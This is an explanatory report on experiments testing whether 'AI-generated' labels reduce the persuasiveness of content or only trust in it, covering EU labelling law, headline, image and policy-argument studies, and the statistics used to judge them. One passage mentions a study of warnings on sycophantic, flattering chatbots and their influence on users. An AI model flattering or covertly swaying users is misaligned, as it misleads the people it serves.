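# Experiments on whether "AI-generated" labels reduce persuasion or only trust

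## What the labels say and how experiments measure trust and persuasion

An AI label is a notice that an artificial intelligence system produced a piece of content or is the partner in a chat. Social media platforms attach these labels to images and videos, and some governments now require them. One hope is that people will be harder to mislead or sway if they know a machine wrote an argument or made a picture. Researchers test this by showing people the same material with and without a label. In many experiments the label lowers trust in the material or its author, but results are mixed on whether it also makes the material less persuasive.

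### What European law now requires

The answer matters most immediately in the European Union, where Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Organisations that use the systems must tell people when content is a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) or an AI-written text on a matter of public interest that no human has reviewed.

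The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed only the marking duty in Article 50, and only for providers with systems already on the market before 2 August. Those providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That date has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies. The regulation's longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk AI systems and do not affect the labelling duties.

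Machine-readable marks are meant for software, so the experiments bear on the notices that people can see. The European Commission expects these notices to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", according to its guidelines page, and to contribute to "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation", according to its press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). A label could help people calibrate their trust and still leave them as easy to manipulate as before.

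### How content was made, and whether it misleads

In the policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, then all at MIT, argued that anyone designing a label has to decide what it is for. A "process-based" label is meant to tell viewers how someone made or edited the content, and an "impact-based" label is meant to stop the content from misleading them. The two goals can call for labeling different content. Using AI to remove strangers from a family photo misleads nobody, while splicing real footage out of context can mislead many people without any AI.

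In this report, an AI label is a process-based notice about AI, and a harm label is a notice that content is false, manipulated or could mislead, regardless of who or what made it. The brief did not cover intent disclosure, a notice that an AI system has been instructed to change the user's opinion.

In 2023 the four researchers found "little direct evidence" on whether labelling AI content works. They were optimistic because studies of fact-checking had found that warnings on debunked posts reduced both belief and sharing. But a fact-checker's warning, which is a harm label, gives readers a direct reason to think a claim is wrong, and an AI label does not. Some direct evidence was available by 2024, when MIT republished the brief in a collection of 25 papers on generative AI. Brown's *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan* summarised that version as finding that labels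 can, under certain conditions, make people less likely to believe misleading AI images.

People seem to understand the difference between labels about how content was made and labels about whether it misleads. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a survey in which Epstein, Rand and two co-authors gave more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China one of nine terms each and asked whether it applied to 20 types of content. Participants associated "AI generated" with content made with AI, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, however it was produced. Yet *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, by the same four researchers, reports that participants said labels of either kind would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place. An AI label describes only how content was made, but readers may still take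 it as a hint about whether the content is true. If they do, accurate content made with AI will lose credibility too.

### The standard experiment and its outcomes

In most of the experiments, researchers prepare versions of an item that are identical except for the label, and a computer randomly assigns each participant to one version. The groups should therefore be alike on average in everything else, so any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce, called the label effect, must come from the label.

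Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) report two typical experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. They showed a total of 7,579 Americans a social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as both AI-generated and misleading, either with no label or with one of several labels underneath. Participants first rated how likely they were to share or "like" the post. They then did an unrelated task, to draw their attention away from the post and the label, before rating their belief in the post's main claims. The plain AI label lowered belief but had little effect on how willing participants said they were to share or like the post, so if the researchers had asked only about sharing, they would have concluded that the label did almost nothing.

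So a good deal depends on what a study asks. At least six outcomes appear in this literature, and summaries often merge them.

| Outcome | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | How accurate is this headline or message? |
| Source trust | How reliable, objective or well-meaning is the author, outlet or chatbot? |
| Trust in news or AI at large | How much do you trust the news media, or AI systems, in general? |
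| Belief in a specific claim | Did the event in this picture happen? |
| Support for a policy | From 0 to 100, how strongly do you support this proposal? |
| Willingness to share | How likely would you be to share this post? |

Researchers have called each of the outcomes in the top three rows "trust." Persuasion is a change in belief or policy support caused by the message. Sharing is separate from both, since people share things because they are funny or shocking as well as because they believe them. Some studies measure outcomes from more than one row. For example, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) measured both perceived accuracy and willingness to share.

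A label can affect one kind of trust without affecting another. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy but still rated them accurate and fair. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews work by Rae in which people trusted the quality of the writing equally but thought writers labelled as AI users were less qualified and had put in less effort. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of warnings on flattering chatbots, measured moral trust, trust in the system's performance and its perceived objectivity separately from one another and from its influence on users.

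The hardest distinction to draw is between perceived accuracy and belief. For a news headline the two are nearly the same, because a person who rates "Mayor resigns" as inaccurate presumably doubts that the mayor resigned. They can differ widely for an argument about tax policy, because a reader may distrust some of the figures and still end up more in favour of the tax.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers write a message in favour of a policy and measure support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after people read it. (The numbers here are invented.) Average support rises from 50 to 60 among readers who see no label and from 50 to 59 among those who see an AI label. Readers also rate the message's accuracy, and the average rating is 70 without the label and 66 with it.

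The message persuades unlabelled readers by 60 − 50 = 10 points and labelled readers by 59 − 50 = 9 points. The label effect on persuasion is therefore 9 − 10 = −1 point, and the share of persuasion lost is 1/10 = 10%. The label effect on perceived accuracy is 66 − 70 = −4 points.

The two scales measure different things, so a drop in accuracy four times as large in points does not mean that the label damaged trust four times as much as persuasion. In percentage terms, persuasion fell more, by 10%, while accuracy fell by about 6% of its starting value (4/70). To compare such effects, researchers often divide each one by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If that is 20 points for both outcomes, the label effects are −0.2 standard deviations for accuracy and −0.05 for persuasion. This allows a fairer comparison, but it does not show how much either loss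 matters.

Measuring what share of a message's persuasive effect a label removes also requires a baseline, either people's answers before they saw the message or the answers of a group that never saw it. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labelled with unlabelled posts but had neither baseline. They could show that labels lowered belief, but not what share of the persuasive effect they removed.

### Compared with what?

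The example could include a third group, whose members read that a human expert wrote the message and who end at 61. The AI label would then lower support by 1 point compared with no label and by 2 points compared with the human label. Both figures are correct, but the comparison with no label is closer to the choice a regulator faces, since Article 50 puts notices where there were none. The comparison with the human label shows how much people care who the author is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) included both comparisons in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

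People in an unlabelled group also guess at the source, and if they already guess "AI", a label adds little. Context affects both that guess and how people interpret a label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

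When only some items in a feed carry a warning, people believe the unlabelled ones more, which researchers call the implied truth effect. An experiment that shows each participant both kinds may therefore overstate the effect a label would have on a single post, because part of the measured difference may come from the unlabelled items gaining credibility.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

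Any experiment samples a limited number of people, so its estimate will be off by some amount. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose the invented study had 500 people in each group, and that changes in support spread with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the label effect, is then

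20 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.26 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For persuasion it runs from −3.5 to +1.5 points, which includes zero, so the effect is "not statistically significant". The data are compatible with a label that removes a third of the message's effect or one that slightly increases it. For perceived accuracy, with the same spread, the interval runs from −6.5 to −1.5, which excludes zero. The researchers could truthfully report a significant fall in perceived accuracy and no significant fall in persuasion. A newspaper might turn this into "labels reduce trust but not persuasion", even though the persuasion interval includes a fall of up to 3.5 points.

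To show that a label has little effect, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set a limit below which they would consider an effect negligible. They then test whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction, usually by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) With limits of ±2 points, the invented study fails this test because its 90% interval runs from −3.1 to +1.1. The study therefore hasn't shown that the label reduces persuasion or that its effect is negligible.

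With 5,000 people in each group and the same 1-point difference, the standard error falls to 0.4 and the 90% interval narrows to between −1.7 and −0.3, so the study now passes. The 95% interval, −1.8 to −0.2, excludes zero. The label effect is therefore statistically significant but too small to matter by the researchers' own standard.

A finding of equivalence depends on how large an effect the researchers count as negligible. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot, with or without a prominent AI label, and counted a label effect as negligible if it was within 3.7 points either way on a 100-point attitude scale. They estimated the label's effect on persuasion at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is within those limits. But the unlabelled chatbot moved people by only 12.6 points,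 so a label could have removed over a quarter of the persuasion and still counted as negligible. The interval is more informative than the limits because it makes a loss of more than about 2 points, or 16% of the persuasion, unlikely.

### Why trust and persuasion can separate

Social psychologists had reason to expect such splits long before AI labels existed. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s onwards, "elaboration" means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People who do this follow the "central route" and change their minds if they find the arguments good. People who lack the motivation or ability to do it follow the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as whether the author seems to be an expert.

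Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on undergraduates with a message in favour of a compulsory final examination. They varied the strength of the arguments, the expertise of the source, and whether the examination would arrive soon enough to affect the students. The quality of the arguments had more influence than the source when the examination would affect the students, and less when it would not. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements endorsed by celebrities or ordinary citizens.

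An AI label is a cue about the source of a message. Participants asked how trustworthy the author is will probably use the label because it is directly relevant. When asked about the policy, those who followed the argument can rely on its reasons, which are the same with or without the label. Trust can then fall without a drop in persuasion. The model predicts a different result for someone who skims a message on a topic they care little about. That person may well judge the message by its label, so trust and persuasion should fall together.

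Labels may affect images differently from written arguments. The quality of an argument for a tax doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a photograph persuades largely because people take it as a record of something that happened. A viewer who learns that AI generated the picture no longer has that evidence, so even a careful thinker should believe the claim less.

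## The case that labels make people believe AI content less

Most of the evidence that AI labels reduce belief comes from experiments on news headlines and misleading images. Both contain factual claims, so researchers can ask people directly whether they think the claims are true.

### Labels on headlines

Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, reported two experiments from before the release of ChatGPT. They showed 4,034 Americans real headlines, half of them true, each with a tag attributing it to a human or an AI reporter. When participants saw only one kind of tag, the AI tag lowered perceived accuracy by 0.076 points on a four-point scale, compared with the human tag. When they saw both kinds, the difference was 0.145 points, almost twice as large. (The paper gives these figures as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, but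 they are fractions of a single scale point. Divided by four, they come to 1.9% and 3.6% of the scale.)

Participants who saw only one kind of tag believed AI reporters' headlines almost as much as human reporters', but they trusted the AI reporters much less. They gave human reporters an average trust rating of 3.30 out of 5 and AI reporters 2.57.

Two features of this design make it a poor guide to what a platform's label would do. It compared an AI tag with a human tag, when most posts carry neither, and it described AI reporters to participants as working with "limited to no human intervention". Altay and Gilardi removed both features in their first study, in which about 1,970 Americans took part in August and September 2023. Each participant saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of them. Some participants rated how accurate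 each claim was and others how likely they would be to share it, in both cases from 1 to 6. The researchers divided them at random into five groups, which saw:

- no labels;
- an AI label on every AI-written headline;
- an AI label on only half of the AI-written headlines;
- an AI label on half of the AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on half of the human-written ones;
- a "false" label on every false headline, and no AI labels.

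Labelling every AI-written headline lowered those headlines' ratings by 0.17 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29). True headlines lost about as much as false ones. Human-written headlines that wrongly carried the label lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, depending on which unlabelled headlines they are compared with. The label therefore made people slightly more doubtful of any headline that carried it, without helping them tell true from false.

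On accuracy alone, the label lowered ratings by 0.21 points. Participants in the same study who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, so the label's effect was about a sixth of that gap. They also rated ChatGPT's versions of the stories 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written versions, a difference about the same size as the label's effect.

A "false" label, which is a harm label, lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, or 9.33 percentage points when divided by the six points of the scale. AI labels lowered ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points. Participants treated "AI-generated" as a reason for some doubt, but not as another way of saying "false".

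Altay and Gilardi also looked for the implied truth effect, but found no significant change in the ratings of unlabelled headlines. The label's effect was similar whether they compared headlines within the same feed or across groups, which suggests that most of the difference came from labelled headlines losing credibility.

The results for sharing are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Its main figure of 0.17 combines accuracy and sharing. For sharing alone, willingness to share AI-written headlines fell by 0.12 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.34 to a rise of 0.10. In a second study in 2024 it fell by 0.10, which was also not significant. But these estimates are fairly close to the ones for accuracy, and in the 2023 data the difference between the two outcomes was not significant. Sharing also had little room to fall, since the average answer was already 2.29 out of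 6. The data don't establish whether the label reduces sharing.

Neither study detected a change in trust in news or journalists. Participants apparently doubted the labelled items, not the press as a whole. Neither study measured attitudes to a policy. Gallegos and colleagues did, and found that labels did not reduce persuasion.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

A true headline is still true if a chatbot wrote it, so readers must be inferring something more from the label. Altay and Gilardi investigated what they infer in a second study, run in March 2024 with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the accuracy of ten headlines and their willingness to share them. One group saw no labels, another saw AI labels without explanation, and three more saw the same labels after reading a definition of "AI-generated".

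| Definition | What participants read | Change in ratings compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | No explanation | −0.10 |
| Weak | A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article; AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |
| Medium | A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources; AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| Strong | AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

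People who received no explanation reacted like people who had read the strong definition. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.02 points, with an interval that extends at most 0.10 points in either direction. Compared with no explanation, the weak definition changed ratings by 0.14 points and the medium one by 0.11. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. On this account, the definitions used by Longoni and colleagues only stated what most readers would have assumed anyway.

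Participants' answers support most of that conclusion. Those who had read no definition agreed most strongly that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale). They tended to disagree that it means AI chose the topic (3.29), so they may assume a person chose it. Because the strong definition changed both AI's share of the writing and its role in choosing the topic, the experiment cannot show which one causes the doubt.

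If the explanation is right, the label's effect on headlines depends on readers' often mistaken guess about how newsrooms work. Altay and Gilardi point out that major news organisations mostly use AI under human supervision. Briefly explaining the label could then remove most of the effect, as could a change in what people assume. The effect was also small to begin with. When the researchers split the 2024 results by country, the unexplained label's effect on perceived accuracy was significant in Britain but not in the United States.

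### Labels on misleading images

An AI label should matter more for an image, because an image's value as evidence depends on how it was made. Wittenberg and colleagues ran their two experiments in 2023, using 14 posts in October and 29 in December. Each participant saw one post. The posts included claims that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while being arrested in New York and that Joe Biden had become a Buddhist.

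In October, a label reading "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.24. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. The AI label's effect differed significantly from that of the "manipulated" label but not from that of the "false" label. By these estimates, the AI label had about 60% of the effect of a "false" label, compared with less than 30% on Altay and Gilardi's headlines. The samples and wordings differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern would fit with people giving AI origin more weight when they judge a picture than when they judge a sentence.

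The December experiment varied the wording more systematically. Some labels described how the image was made, some warned that it "could mislead people", and some did both. The largest fall in belief, 0.34 standard deviations, came from a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with the warning. The difference between this figure and October's 0.14 can't all be credited to the warning, because the two come from different experiments. Within the December experiment, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and its estimated effect was 0.10 smaller with the warning than without it. The AI label alone therefore lowered belief by roughly 0.23, and the warning added about 0.11. The effects of the two messages overlapped, probably because many viewers already took "AI" as a hint that the claim was untrue. Participants said that all of the labels, including those that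 only mentioned AI, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true.

Of the experiments on AI labels, these two are the best evidence that a label can reduce persuasion as well as trust. Participants answered a question about the world, such as whether Biden had converted to Buddhism, and not only about the quality of a post. They answered it after the unrelated tasks, which were questions about emotions and reasoning problems in October, and 19 questions about personal values in December. If the label had only made people wary of a post while they were looking at it, the effect should have faded by then. However, the delay was short, and Wittenberg and colleagues did not contact participants again to see whether the doubt lasted.

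The plain AI label's effect on willingness to share was −0.04 standard deviations in October and −0.07 in December, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. The intervals rule out falls of more than about 0.15 and 0.18. In October, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. A notice saying only that AI made a fake image would therefore do little to help a platform slow its spread.

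Every image in these experiments was misleading, so participants who believed the images less were more accurate. The experiments did not test AI-made illustrations of true things, though Altay and Gilardi's results with headlines suggest that labels would reduce belief in those too. It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain in an ordinary feed, because some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. A larger label, however, might have reduced belief more.

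### Where later experiments disagree

More recent studies make the effect look less dependable, particularly for text. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a brief introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to judge 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but the researchers told different groups that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label.

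Trust in the commenter averaged 3.69 out of 5 with the human label, 2.93 with the AI label and 2.83 with no label. Participants scored the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 when they thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 when they had no information. Sound comments received similar scores whatever the label. Comparison with the unlabelled group shows that the human label made people less critical. Without that group, the results would have suggested that the AI label made people more critical.

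This result casts doubt on studies that use a human label as their only comparison, including the one by Longoni and colleagues. It is weaker evidence against Altay and Gilardi, who compared AI labels with no label and found a small fall. Nahar and colleagues had around 100 people in each group, so the standard error of a difference in trust is about 0.14 standard deviations. That is as large as the effect of the AI label on belief in Wittenberg and colleagues' October experiment, so Nahar and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

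The headline study and the comment study had similar results for hybrid authorship. Comments from a "human with AI assistance" scored 3.39 for trust, almost as high as those from a human, while comments from an "AI with human assistance" scored 3.06. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a machine had polished a person's ideas. This is close to Altay and Gilardi's weak definition, under which the label had no detectable effect.

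A longer text may be harder for a label to undermine. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that gave a total of 1,223 people a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading made no difference either. Warning people in advance that AI is unreliable lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, while debunking its content did. These results may differ from those for headlines because an article gives readers explanations to remember and reason with, whereas someone judging a headline alone has little to go on besides the label.

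An experiment in China found that an AI label made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. Between March and May 2024, 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, four correct and four false, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. A red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" appeared at random on some of them. It lowered the credibility of the correct posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

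The researchers suggest that the notice led people to think of machines as objective, which helped false claims that sounded factual, and as cold, which hurt good explanations. A simpler possibility is that the notice only made people less sure of their own judgement, which would push all ratings towards the middle. The researchers had used a pilot test to choose correct posts that already seemed credible (above 3.5) and false ones that did not (between 1.5 and 2.5), so this would lower ratings of the correct posts and raise ratings of the false ones. The experiment did not measure how sure participants were, so it cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the result conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that true and false headlines lose credibility alike when labelled. The difference might come from the subject matter or from Chinese audiences' more favourable view of AI. Participants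 with more negative attitudes to AI did penalise labelled correct posts more heavily.

The broadest attempt to combine such results is a 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. It covered 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, all concerning misinformation made with AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Labels reduced perceived credibility modestly on average, but the effects varied so widely that the panel advised against relying on labels alone. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), attribute the variation to design, wording, timing and source, and say that a badly made label can backfire. Corrective information given in advance worked more consistently,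 lowering credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The panel's average combines AI labels with harm labels, because Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe the category as labels flagging content as AI-generated "or potentially misleading". Harm labels had a larger effect than AI labels on headlines, and some did on images too, so the average for AI labels alone is probably lower. The panel also found that people have grown more sceptical of fake images over time while finding AI-written text more credible. If viewers now doubt striking pictures even without a label, an AI label may reduce their belief less than it did in 2023.

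## The case that labels lower trust but leave policy views unchanged

Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label made people believe headlines slightly less, and Wittenberg and colleagues found the same for the claims that fake images implied. Labels may affect policy arguments differently, because readers can weigh the reasons for themselves. To show that a label lowers trust without reducing persuasion, an experiment has to find that trust falls but support for the policy does not. Gallegos and colleagues found only that support did not fall, while a British experiment found both.

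### Four policies and three labels

On 1 and 2 July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short argument written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each person read about one of four proposals:

- geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider;
- importing drugs endangers safety controls and the American pharmaceutical industry;
- colleges should pay their athletes salaries;
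- social media platforms should be liable for harmful content that users post.

The researchers drew these claims at random from a set of 56 about emerging issues on which few people have settled views. They wanted opinions that could change, since a label can't reduce the effect of a message that persuades nobody. They asked GPT-4o for 100 words containing two pieces of expert evidence and a quotation from an expert, then corrected its factual errors by hand.

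Participants rated their support for the proposal from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. One group was told beforehand that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another was told that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and a third was told nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average: 9.44 with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The label effects below are adjusted for the policy and, for support, each person's first rating.

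| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | AI label against no label | AI label against human label |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy | 0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) |
| Perceived accuracy | −0.35 (−2.67 to 1.96) | −1.19 (−3.50 to 1.13) |
| Willingness to share | −1.65 (−5.49 to 2.19) | −1.66 (−5.49 to 2.18) |

None of these differences is significant, including those for perceived accuracy, the only kind of trust the study measured. The study therefore can't show that trust falls while persuasion holds. The researchers did not ask how much participants trusted the author, so they could have missed a fall in that kind of trust.

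The result for accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Altay and Gilardi's. Their label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by about 4% of the response scale. The same drop here would be about 4 points, but the interval for the AI label against no label extends only to a drop of 2.67. Something about this label, these messages or these readers seems to have prevented the usual loss of credibility.

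### How much persuasion the label could still have removed

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test on their chatbot label, but Gallegos and colleagues did not run one. Their intervals can still be turned into shares of the average persuasive effect:

- AI label against no label: 1.73 / 9.74 ≈ 18%;
- AI label against human label: 2.89 / 9.74 ≈ 30%.

The data are therefore equally compatible with an AI label that reduces a message's effect by up to about 18% and one that increases it by 20%, compared with no label. A loss near 18% is unlikely because the best estimate is almost exactly zero, but the experiment does not rule out a loss of 10%.

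The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. That difference is 31% of the average persuasive effect, so they planned to detect only a large loss of persuasion. In the published paper, Gallegos and colleagues accept that the sample may have been too small to detect a small real effect, and that small effects can matter across a whole population. In the preprint, they added that any such effect would be too small for reducing persuasion to be the main reason for requiring labels. Whether they are right depends on what a government hopes to achieve, since a label costs little and even a 10% loss of persuasion could be worth having.

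Their brief for policymakers, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (Stanford HAI, 2025), states the result less carefully, referring to labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness". The experiment found no sign that labels reduce persuasion, which is weaker than showing that they can't. The brief's recommendations don't depend on the stronger claim. It advises governments not to rely on labels alone and to also consider media literacy education and limits on how widely AI content spreads.

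### Would another label, message or audience change the result?

The most obvious objection is that the AI label used the word "expert", which could have cancelled out any distrust of machines. A platform's label would read "AI-generated", not "written by an expert AI model". Gallegos and colleagues reply that AI companies describe their models in similar terms and that the human label also contained the word. That makes the comparison between the AI and human labels fair, but the unlabelled group read nothing about expertise. The word could therefore most distort the comparison between the AI label and no label, which is the one closest to a labelling law. The researchers accept that their result may not extend to plainer or more sceptical labels. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the European Union's plain AI label on a chatbot and also found almost no effect on persuasion, so the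 word "expert" is probably not the whole explanation.

The messages may also have been unusually resistant to labels. They consisted mostly of statistics and quotations, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that facts persuade people regardless of who presents them. A label might weaken a personal story more, since an AI has no experiences to report. The researchers expect a larger penalty for messages that imitate a human voice, but they add that AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from its factual style. If so, labels might most weaken the kinds of messages that AI writes less persuasively.

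Because the experiment used little-debated issues, it cannot show how labels work on subjects such as abortion or immigration, where few people would change their minds after reading 100 words. However, using little-debated issues gave the label a good chance to make a difference, since the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people with little stake in an issue should rely more on cues about the source. But participants had to tick a box confirming that they had read the message carefully, which may have made them pay more attention to the arguments than they would while scrolling through a feed.

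Perhaps people ignored the label because they did not believe it. Of the people shown a label, the researchers count 92.0% as believing it, but that includes people who said they had not wondered about the author until asked. Excluding the other 8% increases the AI label's disadvantage against the human label from 1.04 to 1.82 points, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10 (p = 0.063). That is close to significance, and a disadvantage at the lower end of the interval would be 38% of the average persuasive effect.

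This result deserves little weight, for two reasons. First, the exclusions removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. The 57 had correctly doubted that a human wrote the message. If they were harder to persuade, removing them would have made the human label look more effective than it was. Second, among people who believed the label, the AI label's effect compared with no label was still only −0.09.

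Among older participants, those above the median age, the AI label did reduce persuasion, by 3.13 points compared with the human label (−5.80 to −0.46). The average participant was about 40, so "older" here does not mean elderly. The p-value was 0.044 after Gallegos and colleagues corrected for testing two age groups, but they compared twelve subgroups in all, by party, knowledge, education, experience with AI and age. With that many comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance. In the same age group, the difference between the AI label and no label was only −1.36 points and not significant. An experiment designed to compare age groups would be worth running, especially since the sample came from Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, where nearly four in ten already used AI at least once a week.

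### An experiment in which trust fell and support did not

The clearest evidence that labels lower trust but leave policy views unchanged comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. In mid-2024 they surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited from randomly selected postal addresses. This sample is a better guide to the general public than those in most label experiments, which use volunteers from websites such as Prolific.

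Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. The researchers laid it out like a BBC News page and wrote two versions. The one-sided version, headlined "A Brighter Future for All in the UK", described only benefits, such as less poverty and more jobs. The balanced version added critics' warnings about cost, inflation and people giving up work. Half the participants saw an "AI" icon and a notice at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article.

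The label lowered confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also lowered interest in learning more about basic income by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It barely changed support for introducing a basic income (−0.022, p = 0.616) or general concern about misinformation in online news.

The label very probably affected accuracy ratings more than support. The difference between the two effects is 0.141 points, about two and a half times its standard error even if each person's two answers were unrelated. This comparison is needed because one significant and one non-significant result do not by themselves show that two effects differ. A rough calculation from the unweighted results puts the fall at about 0.2 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.03 for support.

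The loss of trust was also smaller among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news organisations had started using it. Among them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. The result agrees with Altay and Gilardi's finding that some definitions of "AI-generated" remove most of the label's effect, and it suggests that the loss of trust may shrink as AI becomes familiar.

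### Did the article persuade anyone?

The finding about support is weaker than the one about accuracy because the notice came at the end of the article. Readers might already have formed an opinion about basic income before they saw it, but they could still take it into account when the researchers asked about accuracy a moment later. The notice's position can't be the only reason support didn't change, since Gallegos and colleagues put their label before the message and also found no effect on support. But a notice at the top of the article might have had more effect.

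The experiment also had no baseline, because everyone read an article and nobody rated their support beforehand. The article may therefore not have changed anyone's views, in which case there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

Results in the paper's appendix partly address this. Support was 0.306 points higher among people who read the one-sided article than among those who read the balanced one. The content therefore influenced opinions, although the experiment can't show whether the one-sided article raised support or the critics' warnings lowered it. Readers also rated the one-sided article 0.101 points less accurate, so the difference in content moved trust and policy support in opposite directions, independently of any label.

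This difference between the articles also provides a better test of the label. A reader who discounts a balanced article discounts the arguments on both sides, so average support might not change. If the label weakens arguments, it should narrow the gap in support between readers of the two articles. That gap was 0.298 points without the label and 0.313 with it. The change of 0.015 has a standard error of 0.089, which gives an interval from about −0.16 to 0.19. The label could therefore have removed about half of the articles' influence, or increased it by more than half. On this test, the British experiment estimates any loss of persuasion much less precisely than the American one, despite having more than twice as many participants.

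### Are political views simply too stable?

Wang and colleagues suggest that people judge accuracy and interest on the spot, whereas their support for a policy reflects long-held political views that one article is unlikely to change. If so, arguments, like labels, should have little effect on support. But in their data, which article people read changed support by more than the label changed perceived accuracy.

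The American experiment also counts against this explanation. Gallegos and colleagues picked issues on which people had weak opinions, and those opinions moved by almost 10 points. If stability protected support from labels, it should have given little protection there, but the label still had no detectable effect. The test is imperfect because perceived accuracy did not fall in that experiment, so there was no loss of trust that could have spread to support. But it does show that a label can fail to affect support even when that support is open to change.

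A simpler explanation that fits both experiments, based on the elaboration likelihood model, is that readers who followed the argument relied on its reasons, which the label didn't change. Neither experiment tested this directly, which could be done by varying the strength of the arguments as well as the label.

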